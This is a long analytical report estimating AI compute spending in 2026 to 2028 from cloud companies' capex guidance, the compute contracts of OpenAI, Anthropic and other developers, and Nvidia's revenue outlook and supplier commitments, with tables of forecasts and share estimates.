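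Capacity rented from other firms causes a larger problem, because adding the capex of specialist cloud firms to that of their customers can count the same server twice. If Microsoft rents a server under a finance lease, both it and the supplier record capex. Under an operating lease, only the supplier does.

Rented capacity also makes the timing of spending less predictable. Microsoft expected capex of more than $50 billion in the September quarter, but the total was about 10% lower because some third-party capacity arrived late. A delay like this moves spending into the next quarter, and sometimes the next year, without changing what the company wants to build.

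Google sells some of its TPUs to outside customers as complete systems, and chips made for sale count as inventory, not capital assets. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026, according to Rijo. The company does not explain the rise, but it reported that TPU system sales had contributed meaningfully to revenue growth, so unsold TPUs probably account for much of the increase. The $11.0 billion that Alphabet put into inventory in those nine months was equal to 8% of its capex over the same period. Its capex therefore understates the computing power its suppliers are producing, and the buyers' spending may not appear in any cloud company's total.

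Growth rates for 2027 are also hard to compare, because Microsoft's fiscal 2027 and Alphabet's 2027 overlap by only six months. Microsoft has given no figure for the second half of calendar 2027.

### How much of the spending is for AI

Capex also pays for offices, Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, and data centres that run ordinary websites and business software. The companies generally do not report AI spending separately, so AI's share has to be estimated. Two rough methods give similar estimates.

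The first method estimates what the companies spent before the AI boom and assumes that this kind of spending has continued. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) puts the capex of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle over the past five years at $1.1 trillion. Working out how much of that came before the boom requires a figure for 2025.

Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce expects those five American companies and four Chinese ones to spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106% from 2025. That implies about $465 billion in 2025 for all nine, and perhaps $400 billion to $450 billion for the American five.

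Epoch AI found that the cloud companies' capex grew about 1.7-fold in 2025, which implies they spent $235 billion to $265 billion in 2024. Subtracting 2024 and 2025 from the $1.1 trillion total for 2021 to 2025 leaves an average of $130 billion to $155 billion a year for 2021 to 2023. If spending unrelated to AI is still at that level, AI accounts for about 80% of the $730 billion midpoint of the 2026 guidance. If spending unrelated to AI has doubled, AI's share is about 60%.

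The second method estimates AI's share of capex from chip spending. Worldwide spending on AI chips was about $196 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's data, and chips make up slightly less than half the cost of a complete AI data centre. Complete sites for all those chips would therefore have cost about $420 billion. If TrendForce's nine companies bought two thirds of the chips, AI accounted for about 60% of their capex that year. If they had bought every chip, the share would have been about 90%.

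AI therefore probably accounts for 60% to 80% of the four companies' 2026 capex, or about $440 billion to $580 billion. The upper half of the range seems more likely, because spending has shifted towards processors since 2025. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that roughly half of Microsoft's capex in the September 2025 quarter went on short-lived assets, meaning processors and replacement equipment. A year later their share was about three quarters, partly because memory prices had risen.

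AI spending is also becoming harder to separate from other spending. Nadella told investors in July that ordinary processors (CPUs) matter as much as AI chips for running agents, which use software tools as well as models. A CPU server bought to run those tools is AI spending in a commercial sense, but it adds no H100-equivalents. A rising AI share of capex could therefore overstate the growth in AI computing power.

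### Outside forecasts for 2027 and later

Forecasters have been more willing than the companies to publish numbers. S&P Global Ratings, which assesses companies' ability to repay debt, published a forecast in August, according to the Chinese news report *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (界面新闻, 2026). A headline listed beside the article *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) gives a September estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley. S&P Global's research division has also published totals from Visible Alpha, which collects forecasts from brokers' analysts.

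| Forecaster | Companies | 2027 capex | Other years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrendForce | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | over $1.5 trillion | $957 billion in 2026 |
| S&P Global Ratings, August 27, 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, SpaceX | over $1.3 trillion | slower growth possible from 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | cloud companies worldwide | $1.2 trillion | – |
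| Visible Alpha consensus, September 2026 | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | – | $5.3 trillion by 2030 |

The 2027 totals differ partly because they cover different companies, so TrendForce's expected growth rate is easier to use than its total. TrendForce raised that rate from 50% to 60%. Applying 60% to the four companies' 2026 guidance gives about $1.17 trillion for 2027.

TrendForce's forecast for 2027 is well above the $820 billion to $900 billion the companies would spend if they kept spending at their pace at the end of 2026. To reach it, they would have to increase spending by roughly 10% to 15% every quarter through 2027, which is about as fast as they have been increasing it recently. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, capex rose 14% at Alphabet, 12% at Meta and 10% at Microsoft.

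The longer forecasts imply much slower growth after that. If the consensus figure of $5.3 trillion covers 2026 to 2030, and the five companies spend at least $730 billion in 2026, at most about $4.6 trillion remains for the next four years, or less than $1.15 trillion a year on average. If they spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, about $1.1 trillion a year would remain for 2028 to 2030, so spending would stop growing or fall slightly.

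According to S&P Global, analysts expect the five companies to account for 52% of all capex by S&P 500 companies in 2028, up from 30% in 2025 and 13% in 2020. These shares allow a rough check on the five companies' 2028 spending. If the five spent $400 billion to $450 billion in 2025, the other companies in the index spent about $930 billion to $1.05 trillion. A 52% share in 2028 would then mean $1.0 trillion to $1.1 trillion for the five if the others' spending stayed flat, and up to $1.3 trillion if it grew 5% a year. Both calculations suggest that analysts expect little growth between 2027 and 2028.

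S&P Global Ratings expects a similar change for a different reason. It sees 2028 as a possible turning point, when companies earn more from their AI investments, revenue grows faster and capex grows more slowly. It does not expect free cash flow at the six companies in its forecast to recover until 2029. Although it lists overcapacity among the risks it is watching, it does not forecast a collapse in capex.

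### How past forecasts compared with spending

Analysts badly underestimated how much Alphabet planned to spend in 2026. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Alphabet’s 2026 capex forecast soars* (2026) reports that just before the company gave its first guidance for the year, analysts expected capex of about $115 billion, according to the data company LSEG, or $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg. That guidance was $175 billion to $185 billion, and Alphabet has since raised it by $20 billion. If it spends $200 billion, the analysts' forecasts will have been about 40% too low.

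Forecasts for a single quarter have been much more accurate, though recently a little high. Alphabet spent $27.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, slightly less than the $28.2 billion analysts expected. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $51.4 billion, about 7% less than the $55.1 billion they expected, according to 凤凰网. Microsoft also spent less in the September quarter than analysts predicted.

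A likely reason for the difference is that companies have already placed most of their orders for the coming quarter, so surprises come mainly from late deliveries, which reduce spending. Over a year or more, managers have time to approve new projects. Analysts also tend to stay close to what a company has already told them. In early 2026 Alphabet had not yet published its plan, and no company has yet published one for 2028.

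One company's experience in one year is weak evidence that the consensus for 2028 is too low. Analysts may have become more generous since then, and companies that already spend nearly all their operating cash flow have less room to exceed forecasts. But the size of the error is a reason to put little confidence in a consensus about spending years ahead. If forecasts are again 40% below actual spending, the five companies would spend about $1.7 trillion to $2.2 trillion in 2028, rather than $1.0 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

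### Chinese companies

TrendForce's total includes four Chinese companies, which are the internet companies Tencent and Alibaba, the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, which founded TikTok. Subtracting the four American companies' guidance from the $957 billion forecast for 2026 leaves $217 billion to $237 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies combined. That range may be too high, because TrendForce may have assumed more spending by Microsoft than the company's latest guidance, which the July change in lease accounting reduced.

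Chinese capex is also a poor guide to AI computing power, because these companies cannot freely buy the best chips. Nvidia's H20, the slower chip it designed for China, was poor value even before the US banned its sale in 2025. Domestic supply is also limited. The highest estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is about 800,000 chips, which would have been only 6% of the computing capacity added worldwide that year even if each had matched an H100. A Chinese company with a large budget may therefore have to accept less computing power per dollar, build data centres before it has the chips to fill them, or leave part of the budget unspent. If it rents capacity abroad instead, the capex is counted under the data centre's owner. TrendForce's nine-company growth rate is therefore not a direct measure of growth in computing power.

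## What OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have contracted for

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in capex totals because they rent most of their computing power. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, the company had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, up from about $50 billion six months earlier. A developer's contracts are therefore the best evidence of its plans. They usually give a sum of money and a number of years, and sometimes the power capacity in gigawatts, but seldom how many chips will be running in a given year.

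A contracted gigawatt may also refer to a building without chips. Anthropic's strategy is to secure sites and power early and put off the larger spending on chips. It arranges for compute 12 to 18 months before that compute becomes available, so much of what it uses in late 2028 may depend on decisions it makes in 2027.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has told investors that it finished 2023 with 0.2 GW of capacity, 2024 with 0.6 GW and 2025 with 1.9 GW. That capacity roughly tripled each year, but Epoch AI estimates that computing power grew faster, quadrupling each year, because newer chips do more work per watt. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025.

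In April 2026 OpenAI told investors that it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and planned to have 30 GW by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. A source told the newsletter that OpenAI could see where another 14 GW might come from. That left about 8 GW of the 2030 target with no likely supplier or site.

OpenAI and its suppliers announced most of its largest contracts between September 2025 and February 2026:

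| Supplier | Announced size | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oracle | over $300 billion, for up to 4.5 GW | five years |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | not stated |
| Amazon | $138 billion, in two agreements | seven and eight years |
| CoreWeave | up to $22.4 billion, in three agreements | several years |

The contracts in the table add up to about $710 billion. Michael Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's total at $750 billion in September, so the table probably covers most of it. OpenAI also rents from Google. The announced sums may no longer be exact, since OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their partnership in April 2026. The Oracle contract alone averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026.

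### Converting OpenAI's 2027 forecast into a growth rate

OpenAI internally forecasts that its capacity will reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, Epoch AI reports. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If the forecast refers to the end of 2027, reaching 12 GW, for example, would require capacity to multiply by about 2.5 each year for two years (the square root of 12 ÷ 1.9).

| Capacity at the end of 2027 | Growth in power per year | Growth in computing power per year |
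| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 GW | 2.3× | 2.6× |
| 12 GW | 2.5× | 2.8× |
| 15 GW | 2.8× | 3.2× |
| 17 GW | 3.0× | 3.4× |

The last column assumes that OpenAI fills all its new capacity with GB200s, which provide about 1.2 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. This is conservative for 2027, when many of the chips installed will be from the more efficient Rubin generation.

Epoch AI uses 12 GW as its example of a "low double-digit" figure. OpenAI would need about 17 GW to keep tripling its power every year, which is more than most people would call low double-digit. The forecast therefore implies that OpenAI's power will grow somewhat more slowly, though better chips could offset much of the effect on its computing power.

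The growth rate implied by OpenAI's forecast depends on when it expects to reach 12 GW. If it expects to do so by the middle of 2027, it has only 18 months, and the rate rises to 3.4 times a year, which would be an acceleration.

OpenAI's longer-term plan implies much slower growth after 2027. Its capacity would grow from 12 GW at the end of 2027 to 30 GW at the end of 2030, or 36% a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 16 GW at the end of 2028.

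### Anthropic's spending

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose from about $3.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $5.6 billion in the second and $9.9 billion in the third, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI's expected spending of $50 billion in 2026 averages $12.5 billion a quarter, which is still more than Anthropic spent in the third quarter, but the gap has narrowed considerably since 2025, when Anthropic's cloud bill was about 42% of OpenAI's.

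Part of the latest increase in spending came from higher prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and told investors that it cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic's computing power therefore probably grew more slowly than its spending that quarter.

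Only part of the spending goes towards better models. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion that Anthropic spent in 2025 to research and training, and $2.7 billion to running models for users. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between the two.

### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic published its commitments in its IPO filing, which it submitted in October 2026 and amended in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to the three large cloud companies, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the SpaceX and equipment-lease figures.

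| Supplier | Amount, $ billion | Period | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | at least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Google, further TPUs | 125–150, estimated | 2028 to 2031 | not in the table of obligations |
| Amazon | at least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
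| SpaceX | up to 120.5 | May 2026 to 2029 | either side can cancel after an initial period |
| Chips leased for dedicated sites | 125.2, before interest | five years | – |

Smaller suppliers add to these commitments. In August, Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a newly launched cloud company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*).

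By November 10 Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments totalled $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030. Of that, Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026, 1.8 times its annualized third-quarter spending. The remaining $381 billion averages $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030.

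On existing contracts alone, Anthropic's spending would nearly double in a year and grow more slowly after that. Both rates are far below its recent fourfold pace. But Anthropic is still signing contracts quickly. Its minimum commitment to Google rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the first two versions of the filing.

The commitments for later years are also less firm. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on unmet conditions or can be terminated, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a specialist cloud firm, ends if Lambda fails to lease a site. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional amount falls due by September 2027, or 6% of all payments due in that first year. The rest makes up about 25% of the payments due after that, a period that includes all of 2028.

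### How much capacity Anthropic's contracts cover

Anthropic signed contracts for 14.8 GW in the 11 months from October 2025, on top of 1 to 2 GW it had reserved earlier. These figures come from The Information's tally of deals in *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*, as reported in ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026). inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists up to 5 GW from Amazon and about 3.5 GW of TPUs that Broadcom will supply between 2027 and 2031.

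A developer can announce far more gigawatts than it has promised to pay for, as Anthropic did in its contract with Amazon. Anthropic's minimum of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site with Nvidia chips costs $8.5 billion a year, so the minimum would pay for 1.3 GW at that price. Amazon's own chips are cheaper, but probably not nearly cheap enough for the minimum to cover 5 GW throughout the contract. To use all 5 GW, Anthropic would almost certainly have to pay well above the minimum.

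Only part of the contracted capacity has a known location. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had tied between 5.9 and 9.6 GW to specific data centres, and forecasts that this capacity will be running in 2028. Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, so its power capacity would have to grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9 a year to reach that range by the end of 2028. Reaching a full 15 GW by then would require a factor of 2.2 a year, which is unlikely on current contracts because deliveries of the Broadcom TPUs continue until 2031.

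In April OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic would have much less capacity, with 3 to 4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 GW at the end of 2027. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, and Anthropic has signed many of its contracts since then. By May some outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026.

### SpaceX as builder and landlord

SpaceX builds data centres for its xAI unit, which develops the Grok models, and rents some of the capacity to competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months. SpaceX described the arrangement as a way to earn money from unused computing power, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除*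 (2026).

The two companies then expanded the arrangement several times, raising its maximum value from about $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion by September and $120.5 billion in October. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month from then on, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). That comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on compute from all its suppliers in the third quarter.

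The price appears to be high. Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in November. If Anthropic rented all of them, $3.1 billion a month would be about $2.36 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI derives a range of $1.30 to $1.60 for long rentals in August 2025 from a SemiAnalysis survey, and prices rose by about 30% in early 2026. Anthropic rents only part of the two sites' capacity, which would make its actual price higher. But SpaceX is adding chips quickly, and a large delivery in December would lower the price.

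Anthropic may be paying partly for flexibility. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire, in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other. The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum, and the binding part covers only months. Cape Fear Advisors expect this to be the first capacity Anthropic gives up, because Anthropic has said it will replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. But *Musk* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November that Anthropic wanted another 10 GW from the company. That would be about seven times all the capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Musk's remark is weak evidence of Anthropic's plans, since he was speaking as the supplier.

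Because SpaceX rents Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the size of SpaceX's sites no longer shows how much compute xAI's models get. xAI used about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Colossus 1 was about half of that. Moving those chips to Anthropic changed the two developers' shares without adding to the world's total. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google. SpaceX planned to have more than a million Nvidia chips running at Colossus 2 by the end of 2026, but has not said how many it will keep for xAI.

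### What Google and Meta keep for their own models

Google and Meta own most of the chips they use and divide them among many purposes. Neither publishes what share of them goes to its leading AI models, so outsiders have to estimate it.

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 5.0 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and was running about 3.4 million of them. Alphabet's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Epoch AI assumes that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, accounts for 35% of that half, because business customers use its Gemini models through Google Cloud, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind 46% of the running compute, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

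Both percentages are largely guesses, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. One check is to compare Alphabet's spending with OpenAI's. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion of central costs in 2025, mostly for shared AI research, while OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development. Google pays less for computing power because it designs its own chips, so DeepMind's research compute could well have matched OpenAI's.

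Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and about 1.7 million were running. Many of them run the systems that choose which posts and advertisements users see. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capex that year would support this core business, but later in the year it hired heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs, its unit for advanced AI. Epoch AI estimates that the unit has about half of Meta's running chips, with a range of 33% to 81%.

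Meta has also begun to rent. By the end of 2025 it had reportedly signed contracts worth about $47 billion:

- **Oracle:** $20 billion, not officially confirmed
- **CoreWeave:** $14.2 billion, to the end of 2031
- **Google:** $10 billion over six years
- **Nebius**, another specialist cloud firm: $3 billion over five years

Together these might cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year, but little of the capacity was available by the end of 2025. Epoch AI attributes all of Meta's rented compute to Superintelligence Labs, so the unit's computing power could grow faster than Meta's capex suggests.

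### Estimating each developer's share of world compute

Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025, given earlier, are based on very different kinds of evidence, and some have wide error ranges. The figures below are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | power capacity it disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
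| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | capacity of its known sites |

The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are calculated by multiplying each company's power by the computing power that a typical mix of chips provides per megawatt. Anthropic's 1,377 MW, at 865 H100-equivalents per megawatt, gives 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Its figure per megawatt is lower than OpenAI's because about half of Anthropic's power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide less computing power per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

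The figure for Anthropic's power capacity is the least reliable input because it comes from a competitor. It implies that Anthropic had nearly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic spent well under half as much on compute that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its chips may have been cheaper. The capacity figure is supported by Epoch AI's estimate that one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had 470,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Anthropic also rented many more chips elsewhere.

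The estimated growth rate also depends on the method. The method based on power puts OpenAI's total at 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, while a method based on its cloud spending puts it at 506,000. Both give about 1.7 million a year later, so OpenAI's computing power grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 22% of the world's running AI chips if installation takes three months and 30% if it takes six, which matches Epoch AI's range of roughly 20% to 30%. The share could be as low as 17% or as high as 38% if the true figures for all three developers were at the bottom or top of their estimated ranges, though errors that large in the same direction are unlikely. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's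 models might add five percentage points.

The share has probably risen since. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had about 18% of running chips at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. If both companies quadruple their computing power in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely in May, they will have nearly 12 million H100-equivalents. If yearly additions worldwide grew 2.5-fold, about 42 million would be running, and the two companies would have about 28% of them.

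## What chipmakers and their suppliers are preparing to produce

Chipmakers have to commit money before their customers pay. Nvidia orders processor wafers, memory and packaging months before it delivers a system, and its suppliers start building factories years before that. Chipmakers' and suppliers' plans are therefore separate evidence about compute spending in 2027 and 2028. Planned production limits how many chips buyers can get, whatever their budgets, and a chipmaker that orders too much ends up with stock it can't sell.

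Chipmakers' plans are not fully independent evidence, though, because they are based partly on forecasts from cloud companies and AI developers. If those buyers are too optimistic, chipmakers and their suppliers will be too. Buyers who expect a shortage may also ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

### Nvidia's outlook in dollars

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, and growth of about 75% in fiscal 2028, which runs from February 2027 to January 2028.

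| Period | Revenue, $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| February–April 2026 | 81.6 |
| May–July 2026 | 96.2 |
| August–October 2026 | 115.8 |
| November 2026–January 2027, guidance | 130.0 |
| Fiscal 2027 | 423.6 |
| Fiscal 2028, if revenue grows 75% | 741 |

The outlook implies revenue of $735 billion to $748 billion in fiscal 2028, depending on where the current quarter falls within its range. Nvidia reported revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, so growth would slow from 96% in fiscal 2027 to 75% in fiscal 2028, though the yearly increase would rise from $208 billion to about $318 billion.

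The current quarter has 14 weeks instead of the usual 13, which makes growth look faster now and slower next year. Without the extra week, the $130 billion would be about $121 billion, only 4% more than in the previous quarter. To reach $741 billion in fiscal 2028, revenue would have to grow from that lower figure by about 18% every quarter, reaching about $230 billion in the quarter ending January 2028. If revenue then stayed at that level, Nvidia would sell about $930 billion of products in the following year, about 25% more than in fiscal 2028. This is an extrapolation, since the company has given no outlook for calendar 2028.

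In August 2026, Nvidia forecast a full year ahead for the first time (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It projected revenue growth of 70%, which Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* put at close to $700 billion, compared with analysts' forecasts of around $570 billion. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief, Colette Kress, said that customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling of revenue, but limited supply held Nvidia's own forecast to 70%. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028. Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November, citing stronger demand and more support from suppliers, according to EconoTimes.

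Market prices support the claim that chips are scarce, although chipmakers have an interest in making it. Anthropic paid significantly more for short-term compute in the third quarter than under its long contracts. *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026) reports Kress as saying in November that some customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips, which date from 2022, at up to twice the original price. Owners of old chips could not charge that much if new ones were easy to get.

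The forecast of a doubling is more doubtful because it may include duplicate orders. Kress said the 75% outlook accounts for whether customers will have their data centres ready and be able to raise the money, so it is probably the better guide to what Nvidia will deliver. The 75% outlook excludes sales of data-centre processors to China.

Sales to the large cloud companies account for only part of this growth. They bought $60 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products in the October quarter, while specialist cloud firms, governments and other businesses bought $47 billion. In August Nvidia expected specialist cloud firms to have 8 GW of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 GW a year earlier. It also expected capex by the five largest cloud companies to rise about 63%, from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. The 75% outlook therefore depends on either chips taking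 a larger share of these companies' budgets or other customers' purchases growing faster.

Nvidia's change of leadership does not seem to have altered its plans. Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him ten days later. According to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026), investors had wondered whether Nvidia would drop its forecast, but Kress raised it while she was running the company. She repeated the 75% figure on December 1 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return*, 2026).

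### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have more than tripled in six months. According to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, they rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly because of memory. The July total consisted largely of long-term contracts with the three big memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron (정, 2026, *엔비디아, 공급망 확보 약정 386조원…"주로 메모리 조달*). By October 25, the commitments had reached $390 billion.

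The $540 billion total that Shilov reported covers more than chip production:

| Commitment at October 25, 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Supplies and manufacturing capacity | 390 |
| Cloud capacity and data centres that Nvidia will rent | 102 |
| Remainder | 48 |
| Total | 540 |

The remainder probably consists mostly of promised investments in other companies, which Nvidia discusses alongside its other commitments in its July commentary. Nvidia also has guarantees of $118 billion, which are too large to be part of the remainder, so most must be on top of the $540 billion. Only the $390 billion is direct evidence of how many chips Nvidia plans to make.

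Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* gives the years in which the $279 billion of supply commitments fell due as of July 26:

| Period | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| August 2026–January 2027 | 92 |
| Fiscal 2028 (almost all of calendar 2027) | 87 |
| Fiscal 2029 (almost all of calendar 2028) | 88 |
| Later years | 12 |

The $88 billion for fiscal 2029 is some of the firmest evidence about 2028 from any company in the supply chain, because Nvidia committed to it by contract 18 months before the fiscal year began. Long-term memory contracts may specify similar quantities each year, with other parts ordered later, so the nearly equal amounts for 2027 and 2028 don't mean that Nvidia expects flat sales.

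If Nvidia's gross margin is 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, as it expects, the products it sells for $741 billion will cost about $204 billion to produce. The July commitments for that year covered a little over 40% of this cost. Just keeping sales at the implied pace of late 2027 would cost about $257 billion in fiscal 2029, and the $88 billion covered about a third of that. Both shares have probably risen, since Nvidia added $111 billion of commitments between July and October.

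Nvidia also seems to be buying ahead. The $92 billion due by January 2027 is well above the roughly $66 billion cost of the products it will sell in those six months. The difference probably pays for inventory and reserved capacity that it will use in 2027.

The October commitments are not necessarily wrong, but they are less certain than they would be in a normal quarter. Nvidia normally files its full quarterly report on the day it announces results. In November it published only the results and a commentary by the finance chief, as footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) noted. Dina's *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (2026) reported on December 5 that Nvidia had found material weaknesses in its internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts reliable.

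Some customers' orders also extend into 2028. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia chips between August 2026 and July 2028, an average of 250,000 a quarter. Nvidia says that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 GW of its systems, with deployments through 2030, but it does not say how much is under contract.

### How much of the growth is price

Nvidia's revenue can rise by 75% without a 75% rise in the computing power it sells. The company may charge more for the same equipment, sell more equipment for each data centre, or supply more data centres. It has not published how much each contributes to revenue growth, but its statements allow rough estimates.

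Price rises take effect at the start of fiscal 2028, so they will apply to nearly the whole year. Futurum Group reports that customers have received notice of price increases for AI servers, in some cases above 15%, because of memory costs. Nvidia's gross margin forecasts, 71% to 72% for the current quarter and 72% to 73% for next year, provide a check on the size of the increases. To reach the higher margin, Nvidia would need to raise prices by about 4% if its costs per unit stayed the same, or about 19% if they rose by 15%.

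| Average price rise | Growth in sales after removing it |
| --- | --- |
| 4% | 68% |
| 10% | 59% |
| 15% | 52% |
| 19% | 47% |

A price rise of 10% to 15% seems most likely, because Kress expects memory prices to go higher in 2027 but the largest reported increases apply only to some products. Removing price rises brings spending growth down to about 52% to 59%, below the roughly 70% to 90% a year needed to keep added capacity on trend.

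Nvidia is also selling more in each data centre. It estimates its potential revenue per gigawatt at $18 billion for its Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. The Rubin figure includes Nvidia's ordinary processors (CPUs), several kinds of networking, and especially fast answer-generating chips from its partnership with Groq. Much of the increase therefore pays for better or additional equipment rather than inflation.

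As a result, the electrical capacity that Nvidia's customers need will grow much more slowly than its revenue, though computing power will grow faster than capacity. If data centres stay at 93% of the company's sales, fiscal 2027 sales would equip about 16 GW at $25 billion per gigawatt, and fiscal 2028 sales would equip about 17 GW at $40 billion. The true increase in capacity will be larger, because Nvidia is already selling some Rubin systems, will still be selling Blackwell next year, and will have customers who do not buy the full set.

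CPUs complicate the conversion further because they add revenue but no H100-equivalents. Nvidia expects its CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028, and in August it put demand for its server CPUs at about $20 billion.

### Chips from Google, Amazon and AMD

Google's TPUs are the largest alternative to Nvidia's chips. The 800,000 that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 would come to 3.2 million over a year even if shipments stopped growing. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors in March 2026 that he expected more than $100 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2027, from Google and several other customers. He also said that Broadcom had secured the wafers, memory and substrates it needed through 2028. (A substrate is the small board on which a finished chip sits.)

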